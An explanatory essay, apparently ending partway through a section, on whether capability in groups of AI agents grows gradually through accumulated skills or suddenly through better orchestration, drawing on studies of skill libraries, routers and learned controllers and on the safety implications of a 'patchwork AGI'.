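# How capability grows in groups of AI agents: accumulated skills or new orchestration

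## What the question asks

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work on a task together. Each program, called an agent, runs on a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A group of agents can finish work that no single member could finish alone. Researchers disagree about whether this extra ability grows gradually, as the agents acquire more know-how and better tools, or in leaps, when someone finds a better way to divide and check the work.

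In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe two ways a network of agents might come to have general, human-level ability. The transition may "either be gradual, where skills slowly accumulate, or rapid and sudden". The sudden version would follow the arrival of a smarter orchestration framework, meaning software that is better at assigning tasks and choosing the right tools for each one. Either people or an automated process might introduce it. Tomašev and colleagues do not choose between the two possibilities in this two-sentence passage.

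### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Most safety research treats AGI as one model that one company trains, tests and releases. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. An agent would pass a task it couldn't do to a better-suited agent, or several agents would split the task into pieces they could handle. Drexler made a similar argument earlier, in his 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from coordinating many narrow AI services than from one system.

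The paper's argument starts from the unevenness of present AI systems. A model may reason at PhD level on one problem and then fail at a trivial one. Developers add to this unevenness by wrapping models in software with different tools and fixed procedures for a particular trade. Such software often makes an agent less general, so agents specialize, and a network of specialists can cover one another's gaps. Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. The paper says most models could complete only software tasks that would take a human less than three hours. By February 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on recent model releases. But the argument depends only on different agents having different weak spots, and the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't by itself remove those.

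Their next reason is cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and the market fills with specialists. Developers then put their effort into routers, programs that send each job to a suitable agent. This argument is meant to hold even if frontier models become much cheaper, because a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. This seems the weakest part of the case, because coordinating agents adds to the expense. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured a coordination overhead of between 58% and 515% over a single agent, depending on how the agents were connected. An overhead of that size would cancel out a slight saving per agent, although a router that sends each job whole to one specialist would avoid most of the overhead.

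Specialists also need to be able to reach each other. Two common standards now help with this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that the spread of such standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents. They add that the cost of connecting agents will determine how dense the network becomes, and that its complexity could rise very quickly if this cost fell to near zero. Such a sudden change would require no new skill or better coordinator, a possibility that the two-sentence passage does not cover.

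The network doesn't need a centre, since agents might borrow or buy skills directly from each other. It also doesn't have to be purely artificial. If people did only narrow jobs for the network while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work, it would still be a patchwork AGI in the paper's weaker sense of the term.

### A team of four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and hands out the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can write and run code, uses those figures and the market news to analyse trends. Agent A then merges everything into a summary.

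An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reasons, uses tools and reacts to the results. The underlying model is the trained language model itself, without the software around it. The four agents in the team could all run on the same underlying model and still differ, because they have different tools and instructions. A collective is two or more agents whose work is combined.

A skill is reusable know-how that an agent can call on, in the form of written instructions, a script, a tool or a specialist agent. Agent D's code runner is a skill, and the whole of Agent C is a skill from Agent A's position. Some collectives keep their skills in a skill library, where agents can search for skills, reuse them and add new ones. Orchestration is the set of rules and components that determine how the work is split, who does what, who talks to whom, and how the results are checked and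 merged. Agent A is an orchestrator because it carries out the orchestration centrally. A collective without an orchestrator still has orchestration, even if it is only a rule about which agents may message each other.

Kim and colleagues define an agent system more formally as a set of agents, the environment they share, a communication pattern and an orchestration policy. Each agent consists of a language model that does the reasoning, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. The agent picks an action, the environment returns a result, the agent adds both to its history, and the loop repeats. A system with one agent counts as single-agent even if that agent reviews its own work.

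The communication pattern fixes who can send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues compare four:

- Independent agents work in isolation and send their outputs to an aggregator.
- In a centralised system, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each of the other agents. The financial-report team works this way.
- In a decentralised system, every agent can talk to every other.
- A hybrid has an orchestrator and also some direct links between the other agents.

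The orchestration policy specifies what the pattern leaves open: how to combine the agents' outputs (by majority vote, for example), whether an orchestrator may overrule another agent, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when to stop.

A collective grows by the skill pathway when someone adds or improves skills, by changing the agents' tools and memories or bringing in a new specialist. It grows by the orchestration pathway when the communication pattern or the orchestration policy changes while the skills and the model stay the same. A better underlying model changes each agent's reasoning component, and some researchers think that most gains come from better models.

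The line between skills and orchestration is less clear in practice. Adding Agent D to the team brings in a skill, but Agent A also needs a new rule about when to use it. Similarly, a written instruction that tells Agent A to split any filing of more than a hundred pages among three readers may be stored in the skill library, but it governs how the team divides its work. It makes sense to classify such an instruction by what it changes, so this one counts as orchestration wherever it is stored.

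A team of four agents may also outperform one agent simply because it can do more computing. Researchers therefore compare a collective with a single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent on the same tasks with the same model and tools. In an equal-compute comparison, the single agent may also use as much computation as the whole collective. Kim and colleagues approximated this by matching the total number of reasoning rounds, so a lone agent got proportionally more rounds than each team member. This precaution matters because, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, today's collectives often gain efficiency from working in parallel and not from real specialisation. Their specialisation tends to be superficial, since the "specialists" are frequently one general model with different prompts.

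### Source and shape

The sentence in *Distributional AGI Safety* pairs skills with gradual growth and orchestration with sudden growth. This combines two separate questions, whether a gain comes from skills or orchestration and whether it happens gradually or suddenly. The definitions don't require this pairing, though it is natural, since skills tend to arrive one at a time while a new framework can replace an old one all at once.

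Other writers have taken positions on the source without committing to the matching shape. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) comes closest to the pure skills view. It argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would count as genuine general intelligence, and that AGI may already be emerging as specialised capabilities gradually accumulate. Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models already supply the necessary store of patterns. The main bottleneck is a missing layer that checks how a system uses those patterns, keeps track of its state and decides when it should settle on an answer. This claim about source leaves the shape open, because Chang describes the layer as a stack of several levels that engineers would have to build, and they could build it slowly.

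Genewein and colleagues separate the same two sources within a longer list of ways AI might improve itself. One is the build-up of reusable products of past thinking, such as tools, proofs and notes, which they compare to human culture. The other is the division of labour. Their example is that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm and hunt for his food, even with access to every scientific text of his time. They also describe how gains from this form of organisation could build up gradually, as specialisation frees resources, the collective spends them on growing, and the larger collective has room for specialists that were not worthwhile before.

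So there are four combinations. A restaurant kitchen can supply an example of each.

| Source of the gain | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | The cooks learn one new dish a month, and the menu slowly gets longer. | The kitchen hires its first pastry cook, and a whole dessert menu opens that evening. |
| Orchestration | After each service the head chef moves a few duties around, and orders go out slightly faster every week. | Each cook used to make whole orders. One night the chef gives every cook a station instead, and the kitchen serves twice as many tables. |

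The financial-report team can also illustrate the two combinations that the original passage leaves out, a sudden gain from a skill and a gradual gain from orchestration. Suppose the team lacks Agent C. It can find filings and analyse numbers, but it can't get the numbers out of the filings, so it produces no reports that need them. Once a document reader is added, it can produce those reports immediately. Now suppose the team is complete, and an engineer revises Agent A's instructions every week, for example to require a second source or a recalculated total. The reports get a little more accurate each time, although the team's skills have not changed.

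The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence of what caused the growth. We can't conclude from a sudden jump in a collective's score that a new orchestrator was responsible, or from a smooth rise that skills were accumulating.

### What counts as a jump

"Sudden" needs a measure. A jump, here, is a gain at one point in time that is large compared with the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for such events, worked out a way to put a number on them. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers ask how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once:

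size of the jump = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier rate of progress − time that actually passed

In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. It now stands at 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years of progress.

The natural unit for a jump in the capability of a group of agents is a month of progress at the group's earlier rate. Suppose a team completes 40% of a fixed set of tasks and has been gaining one percentage point a month. Two months later, with a new orchestrator in place, it completes 54%. That gain would have taken 14 months at the earlier rate, so the jump is 12 months.

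AI Impacts calls a jump moderate from ten years and large from a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and bridges. They are far too coarse for language-model agents, which have only a few years of history behind them. A recent record shows the scale that is more usual in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, merges many benchmarks into one index of model capability, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous high of 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. Five points are about four months of progress at the old rate, and the jump is smaller than that once the time since the previous record is subtracted. (This was a gain by a model, not by a collective.)

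The result depends heavily on which earlier trend one picks. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record sizes of Royal Navy ships between 1637 and 1876 contain several jumps of more than ten years' progress if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbolic curve. Similarly, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the two-month gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, at roughly six months of earlier progress by one method and 8.6 by another. The next Opus model, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. A jump in level therefore doesn't prove that later progress will be faster, and AI Impacts generally waits for a second fast step before it assumes a new, steeper trend.

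Two further difficulties matter for collectives in particular. The first is that a collective is most interesting when it does something no agent could do before, but then the earlier score and rate of progress are both zero, so the formula makes the first success an infinitely large jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases apart because every measure that starts at zero has one such jump. The second is that equal gains in score may not be equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 40% to 54% on a set of tasks may be a big improvement or a small one, depending on how hard the newly solved tasks are. A jump on one measure is therefore more convincing if it also shows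 up on others.

### Why the answer matters for safety

People who planned by the old trend also lose as many months of warning as the size of the jump. A regulator who expected a certain collective ability in a year, and needed that year to prepare, would be unprepared after the 12-month jump in the example above.

The source of a gain in capability also matters for safety. Tomašev and colleagues note that most existing safety methods assume a single system that its developer can examine. If a new orchestrator made a network far more capable, each agent could be unchanged since it passed its tests, and retesting the agents one by one would find nothing new. A developer who builds a modular AGI on purpose can add safeguards along the way. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork AGI that forms spontaneously among agents with different owners and might go unrecognised at first. They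 propose, among other things, tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete.

Gradual growth would leave more time for this. But if a network gains skills one by one, there may be no clear moment when the capability arrives, and each addition may look harmless to whoever approves it.

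## The case for gradual growth through accumulated skills

The argument for gradual growth has five premises:

1. A hard task requires many separate skills.
2. Many developers and agents add skills, usually one at a time.
3. Each new skill helps with only a small share of all tasks.
4. A skill persists once someone has saved it.
5. Agents can share skills with one another at almost no cost.

If these all hold, the ability of a collective is the sum of many small contributions, and it should rise smoothly.

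A simple calculation gives the shape of the curve. Suppose that each skill lets a collective complete a random 1% of all tasks. With n skills, it can then complete

share of tasks = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 40% of tasks with 50 skills, 63% with 100 and 87% with 200. No skill adds more than one percentage point, and later skills add less because the collective can already do more of the tasks they help with. The curve would look different if a few skills mattered far more than the rest. For example, an agent that gains the ability to run code might improve on a third of its tasks at once. The calculation also assumes that a single skill can complete a task, which is hard to reconcile with the first premise. A task that needs several skills may become possible suddenly when the last of them is added.

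### How a skill library works

The modern skill library comes from Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built to play the video game Minecraft (*Voyager*, 2023). The researchers never retrained its underlying model, GPT-4. Instead, Voyager learned by writing a short program for each new task, such as crafting a pickaxe, and keeping the programs that worked.

Voyager's agent writes a program to solve a task, runs it, reads any error messages and tries again until a separate call to GPT-4 confirms that the task has succeeded. Voyager then saves the program with a short description of what it does. When a new task comes up, the agent receives the five programs whose descriptions match it most closely. New programs can call old ones, so later skills build on earlier ones. Voyager revises programs mostly before saving them, while later systems also repair saved skills that fail on a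 new task.

Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier agents in the comparison. Without the library, its progress levelled off later in the game. The confirmation step mattered even more, since Voyager found 73% fewer items without it. Voyager's finished skill library also helped AutoGPT, an older agent, complete some tasks that it had failed on its own.

*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cycle to whole agents. An orchestrator splits a request into parts and writes a sub-agent for each, as a Python program that can use tools such as a web browser. If a sub-agent works, the orchestrator can save it with a page of documentation. On a later request, the orchestrator looks through the saved sub-agents, tries a likely one, and edits its code if it fails. One sub-agent that wrote descriptions of software projects could at first handle only a single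 project. After two rounds of editing, it could identify the project from the request.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks and then on 15 similar ones. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the orchestrator, which saved code, wrote an average of 2,971 tokens (word fragments) per task in the second batch. An agent that started from scratch wrote 7,022, and an agent that saved written lessons instead wrote 6,210. Results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured saved code.

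This is evidence that a library saves effort, but much weaker evidence that it makes a collective more capable, because every system in the test finished every task without a runtime error. Each task in the second batch also closely matched one in the first (a chart of Japan's population instead of China's, for example), and the token counts leave out the sub-agents' usage.

### A shared format for skills

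Sharing skills is easier if everyone writes them in the same way. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a format called Agent Skills, which other companies' agents now support. A skill in this format is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a one-line description and continues with instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. An agent initially sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, so an unused skill adds only a line or two to what it reads. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads the full instructions and opens the other files as needed.

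A skill of this kind is stored outside the model, so it can outlast the model it was written for. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare this with retraining, which is expensive and can make a model lose old abilities while it learns new ones. But they note that an unchanged model limits what the agent can do with better tools.

The main benefit for a collective is that only one member has to learn each skill. If 100 agents each learn one skill a week and keep it to themselves, each has 52 skills after a year. If they share, each has 5,200, minus any duplicates. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of sharing between two agent systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the documentation for sub-agents that AgentFactory had saved, then used one to transcribe a spoken request and another to create the spreadsheet the speaker wanted.

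Growth can be fast even when skills are added one at a time. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 37,000 public skills in its January snapshot and about 2,014,000 at the end of April 2026, though the larger figure counts a skill twice if two sources list it. For a particular collective, growth may not even be gradual, since a group that connects to a public library for the first time receives months of other people's additions in one day.

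### How much skills help

Most of those two million skills have never had a proper test. SkillsBench attempts to provide one with 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Nearly all of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour, and an automatic test determines whether the agent has passed. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times without skills and three times with a set of expert-written skills. The instructions did not specify which skills to use.

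Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The effect varied widely by task, and on 13 of the 87 tasks agents did slightly worse with skills than without. On a task that involved identifying flood-prone places from river data, agents passed 1.9% of the time without skills and 68.5% with a skill that named the standard statistical method and explained how to run it. That skill would be useless for almost anything else, which fits the premise that each skill helps with a small share of tasks.

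The average gain in SkillsBench overstates what skills add to ordinary work, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, cites a separate test of public software-engineering skills in which the average gain was only 1.2%. SkillsBench also tests single agents, so it does not measure how well an agent in a collective can find out which other agent has a skill it needs, as it may have to do.

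### Can agents write their own skills?

The case for gradual growth depends on agents adding useful skills themselves, because otherwise growth will depend on how fast people can write them. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the combinations. One agent session wrote skills for a task, and a new session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

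| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills made all three agents worse, though the size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), another survey of agent skills, reports a loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists enough changes to the tasks since then that results from different versions aren't directly comparable, but neither version shows a benefit from self-written skills.

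Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the second session never looked at the skills. In some Claude runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. Other skills contained errors stated confidently. For one task, the agent wrote a script that accepted its own implausible output because its limits on plausible results were too loose.

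The best reply is that this experiment left out the first step of the cycle. The instructions told the first session to write skills and not to solve the task, so it had no working solution to save. Voyager and AgentFactory save a skill only after it has worked. Checking seems to make a large difference in other systems too. Yubo Li reports that the checking component of CoEvoSkills, a system that writes and tests its own skills, added about 30 points.

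Agents can also build skills from human material. In *Resource2Skill*, Fan, Di and colleagues (2026) had a model extract skills from tutorial videos, code and articles, and kept only those that passed five automatic checks. The resulting libraries raised the average score on design and office tasks from 45.0% to 56.8%. So the premise that agents can add useful skills seems right when they have a tested solution or a good source to work from, but it is doubtful for tasks where nobody can easily tell whether a solution is correct.

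### Do later skills still add anything?

Fan and colleagues tested whether a skill library stays useful as it grows, since skills overlap and a larger library might stop helping even if every entry is good. They gave the same agent larger and larger portions of a library. Scores rose with library size in all seven kinds of work tested, including spreadsheets, web pages and 3D scenes. The first 200 skills added between 3.1 and 14.2 points. Going from 400 skills to the full library of up to about 1,000 added at most 0.8 points.

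This is close to the curve from the calculation above and is the most direct evidence that accumulating skills produces smooth growth. It also supports the objection, since growth nearly stopped after 200 skills. However, the tasks stayed the same while the library grew, so a good library would eventually run out of tasks to improve. Fan and colleagues so collected a second set of tasks that their existing library of 891 skills did not cover. Adding up to 100 new skills raised the score on those tasks from 41.2% to 62.8%, while the same procedure added only 0.7 points on the standard tasks.

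A collective can therefore keep improving if developers add the kinds of skills it lacks. Adding more of the kinds it already has will help very little, and the number of skills in a library is a poor measure of what its users can do.

### Finding the right skill

The more serious problem with a large library is that an agent has to find the right entry. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked two models to name the right skill for each request. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time from libraries of 20 or fewer, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200. For GPT-4o-mini, the curve that fits the results is approximately

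accuracy = 0.97 ÷ (1 + (n ÷ 92)^1.72)

where n is the number of skills. If the agent needs every skill equally often, then n times this accuracy is roughly the number of skills it can actually use. That number peaks at about 45, in a library of about 110 skills. At 200 skills it is down to about 40, so the additional 90 skills have made the agent slightly worse.

The exact figures deserve little weight, because both models (the other was GPT-4o) are old and Yubo Li's survey cites much milder results for the same experiment, with 64% accuracy at 256 skills. The cause of the errors is more informative. Neither model made mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell when Xiaoxiao Li added skills with similar descriptions. A library that many people fill independently will contain a lot of near-duplicates.

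Newer studies find a slower decline. In *Skill-Use* (2026), agents did worse as their library grew from one skill to ten, but performance barely fell further at 30. Most failures came from agents that used no skill at all, and only a few from agents that picked the wrong one. *SkillZip* (2026) tests libraries of 200 to 100,000 skills. An existing retrieval method ranked the right skill first 72% of the time in the smallest library and 42% in the largest. The paper's own method, which ranks sections of skills instead of whole skills, fell from about 78% to 65%. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) follows links between skills that depend on one another. In libraries of 1,000 and 2,000 skills, it still did clearly better than showing the agent every skill. Better retrieval slows the decline, though Yubo Li concludes that no method has been shown to remove it in general.

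Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured what this does to finished work. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of about 34,000 public skills, and made the conditions more realistic step by step. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert-written skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
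| Expert-written skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2 |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| A search of the public collection, with the expert-written skills added to it | 40.1 |
| A search of the public collection alone | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when a large public library replaced a few well-chosen skills. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the public library than with no skills.

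Liu and colleagues partly remedied this by letting the agent attempt the task first and then rewrite the skills it had found to suit it. This raised the score from 40.1% to 48.2%, but did not help when the expert-written skills were missing from the collection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test with no specially written skills, searching the public collection of 34,000 skills raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4%, and rewriting the results raised it to 65.5%. Public skills therefore helped on ordinary tasks, but the gain was less than four points until the agent adapted them.

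These results weaken the separation between the skill and orchestration pathways. When Fan and colleagues gave agents random skills from a good library, the agents scored 58.0%, barely above the 57.3% they scored with none. With the best method of choosing skills, they scored 68.9%. Nearly all the library's value depended on the selection method, and Tomašev and colleagues include identifying the right tools among the jobs of an orchestration framework. A library could grow steadily for a year with little visible effect, then become far more useful within days because someone improved the search.

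Skills persist once saved, but websites and software change, and as a library grows, old skills get in the way of good ones. Yubo Li cites an experiment with AutoRefine, a system that regularly merges and deletes skills. Without this maintenance, the library in a travel-planning test grew 4.5 times as large, the share of it in use fell from 71% to 8%, and the pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Growth through skills therefore requires continued work on the old ones, which probably slows the growth but leaves it gradual.

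### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler makes the same argument on a larger scale. He describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of these services develop new ones. On this view, general intelligence is the ability of the whole collection to produce a suitable service whenever someone needs one.

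If developing a service is itself a service, a collective can develop the skills it lacks, as Resource2Skill does on a small scale when it looks up tutorials for a task its library doesn't cover. Growth could then speed up, because better development services produce the next ones faster. Each step might remain small while total capability rises very quickly.

The obvious objection is that one integrated system may do the same work more efficiently. Since 2019, single language models have absorbed many jobs that could have been separate services. Xiaoxiao Li found that one agent with a list of skills could replace teams of three or four agents on simple benchmarks, with similar accuracy and about 54% fewer tokens. One agent can't replace a team whose members need different underlying models or private information, which would often be the case among agents with different owners. The objection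 also counts more against Drexler's picture of separate agents holding the abilities than against his picture of a growing stock of abilities, since the single agent still relies on a list of skills.

### The comparison with human culture

Humans are the best-studied example of a collective that accumulates skills. No individual could invent a seagoing canoe from nothing, but people can learn how to build one and make a small improvement. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, set out a simple model of when this process works. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and occasionally one is better. The average change in skill per generation is then

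change = spread × (ln N + 0.577) − loss

Here N is the number of learners, "loss" is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and "spread" is how much the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to produce a copy that happens to be better than the original. If the loss is seven times the spread, a group needs about 616 learners to keep a skill at its present level, and a smaller group will gradually lose it. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

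Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania*, found a similar pattern in the fishing tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size with a computer game in which people learned to make arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. The historical evidence is disputed, however. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue that population size does not explain the archaeological record. Ten islands is also a small sample.

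The analogy holds in that both people and agents can build on a stock of know-how that outlasts its contributors, and more contributors can find more improvements. It fails on copying loss, the main subject of Henrich's model. Computers copy files perfectly, so even a very small group of agents should never lose a skill in the way that Tasmanians may have. A stored skill can still go unused because an agent fails to find it or ignores it, and this problem is worse in larger groups because they fill the library faster. People also get better at a skill by practising it, whereas an agent with an unchanged model has to write down whatever it learns.

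Groups of agents may also have less variety than groups of people. In Henrich's model, improvements come from variation among learners. A thousand agents that run on the same language model will tend to have similar ideas, so they may contribute far fewer improvements than a thousand people. More contact would not necessarily help. *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) compared groups in which everyone could see everyone else's solutions with groups of the same size that had only partial contact. Members of the fully connected groups copied the same early successes and stopped exploring. The partially connected groups kept several approaches alive and combined them into solutions that the fully connected groups never reached. A skill library that immediately shows every new skill to every agent could reduce exploration in the same way.

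## The case for sudden growth through new orchestration

A collective can fail at a task even when its members have every skill the task requires. The financial-report team would fail if Agent A sent a filing to the agent that writes code instead of the one that reads documents, or if it accepted a revenue figure from the wrong year. The case for sudden growth depends on many failures being like these, caused by how the collective splits, routes or checks its work. A better orchestrator could then correct the same mistake across thousands of tasks at once. Because an orchestrator is software, its developer could also copy it to many networks within days without retraining a model.

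A simple formula shows why the gain could be large:

share of tasks completed = coverage × execution

Coverage is the share of tasks for which the collective has all the necessary skills. Execution is the share of those tasks that it carries out correctly. With 80% coverage and 50% execution, a collective completes 40% of its tasks. A new orchestrator that raised execution to 75% would bring this to 60% on the day it was installed. For a collective that had been gaining one percentage point a month, that is about 20 months of progress. If developers instead added every missing skill and kept the old orchestrator, the collective would reach only 50%.

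The formula also implies that no orchestrator can take this collective past 80%. It assumes that execution starts out poor and that one new orchestrator improves it for most kinds of task. There is some evidence on both points.

### What better routing could add

A router, the simplest kind of orchestrator, reads a request and sends all of it to one of several models. To measure how well a router chooses, researchers first run every model on every question. They then compare the router's score with that of an "oracle", an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The difference between the two scores measures ability that the models have but the router doesn't use.

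This difference is large. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers score a few points above the best single model, and the oracle scores about twenty points above the best router. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with a total of 33 models. The leading methods performed about equally well. The best router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model in its pool, and some routers matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from a different set of models.

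Current routers seem to learn mainly which model is good at which subject. They send mathematics to one model and code to another, and they miss the questions on which an unlikely model happens to be right. For about 12% of the questions in one LLMRouterBench test, three or fewer of the 20 available models could give the right answer. Two of the best routers got only about a quarter of these questions right. Choosing perfectly on those questions alone would have raised their overall scores by up to nine points.

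So the premise that networks already have unused ability is right, at least for collections of models that answer single questions. It is less clear whether anyone can build a router that uses it. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that many level off at a similar point, far below the oracle. More training data, larger text encoders and further training of the whole router added only 1.24 points on average. A router has to predict which model will succeed before any of them has tried, and the wording of a question may not contain enough information to predict that. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving the router part of an answer, or a measure of the model's confidence, before it decides. That would probably help, but it means running models on attempts that the router then discards.

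The oracle's score is also too high because it includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. The oracle's score counts that question as correct, although a router would have no basis for picking the right guess. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) identifies a general form of this bias, the "optimizer's curse", in earlier estimates of what routing could achieve. Better routing alone would therefore probably add less than twenty points.

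This limit applies only when one model does the whole task. An orchestrator that splits a task among several agents, or has one agent check another's work, may outperform the oracle by completing tasks that no model in the pool can complete alone.

### A learned controller

When Tomašev and colleagues write about a smarter orchestration framework, they cite several existing systems, including the "puppeteer" from *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The puppeteer is a controller with its own language model, separate from the agents it directs. At each step it reads the task and the agents' output so far, then chooses which agent should act next. The agents differ in their underlying models, tools and type of reasoning. For example, one might break a problem into parts, while another criticises a draft. The steps stop after a small number,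 or earlier if the controller picks an agent whose only function is to end the process. A majority vote then decides the final answer.

Dang and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error and left the agents unchanged. After each task, the controller received a reward of roughly

reward = quality of the answer − 0.1 × cost of the computation

and the training then made choices that had led to high rewards more likely. Any improvement during training therefore came from orchestration.

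The tests covered arithmetic with very large numbers, multiple-choice questions, software writing and sentence writing. With a pool of large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average score rose from 0.689 before training to 0.773 after it. With a pool of small models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the scores for arithmetic and software fell. However, when every agent ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the average from 0.507 to 0.615. Perhaps the mixed pool of small models was already close to the best it could do. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such methods, the puppeteer's key limitation is that the agents' skills are fixed, so the existing pool limits the gains.

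The gain of about eight points during training is a better estimate of the new orchestration's effect than the larger gap between the agents and the best large model working alone, which scored 0.586. The agents had software that the lone models lacked, and they could run code, which helps a great deal with long arithmetic. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may need less direction.

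Token use also fell during training in almost every setting. With large models, the controller learned to rely on a few strong agents and to stop earlier. It also learned when not to use a collective. In one example, two agents at first exchanged messages about a problem, but after training a single agent did all the reasoning.

The controller improved through many small updates, so the researchers saw gradual growth. Users would see a sudden gain if a developer kept the training private and released only the finished controller.

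Longer jobs make this kind of training harder. If an orchestrator makes a hundred decisions and receives one reward at the end, it learns little about which decision was wrong. *E³-Orch* (2026) addresses this by having the orchestrator divide a job into milestones, revise the plan as the work proceeds, and receive credit for each milestone. Other developers train coordination into the underlying model, in which case the gain comes from a better model.

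### A new specialist for each subtask

In most collectives, a developer decides in advance which specialists there will be. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, let the orchestrator create a specialist whenever it needs one. It does so by filling in four fields:

- Instruction: what the new agent should achieve, and how to tell whether it has succeeded.
- Context: the parts of the earlier work that the agent needs to see.
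- Tools: what the agent may use.
- Model: which underlying model it runs on.

The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. Each new agent works on its subtask and returns a short summary, any files it has produced, and a record of errors if it failed. The orchestrator then decides on the next subtask. In the financial-report example, it might create a document reader that sees only the cash-flow pages of one filing, and a different reader for the next filing. Irrelevant material can distract a language model, so much of the benefit may come from keeping that material away from the agents.

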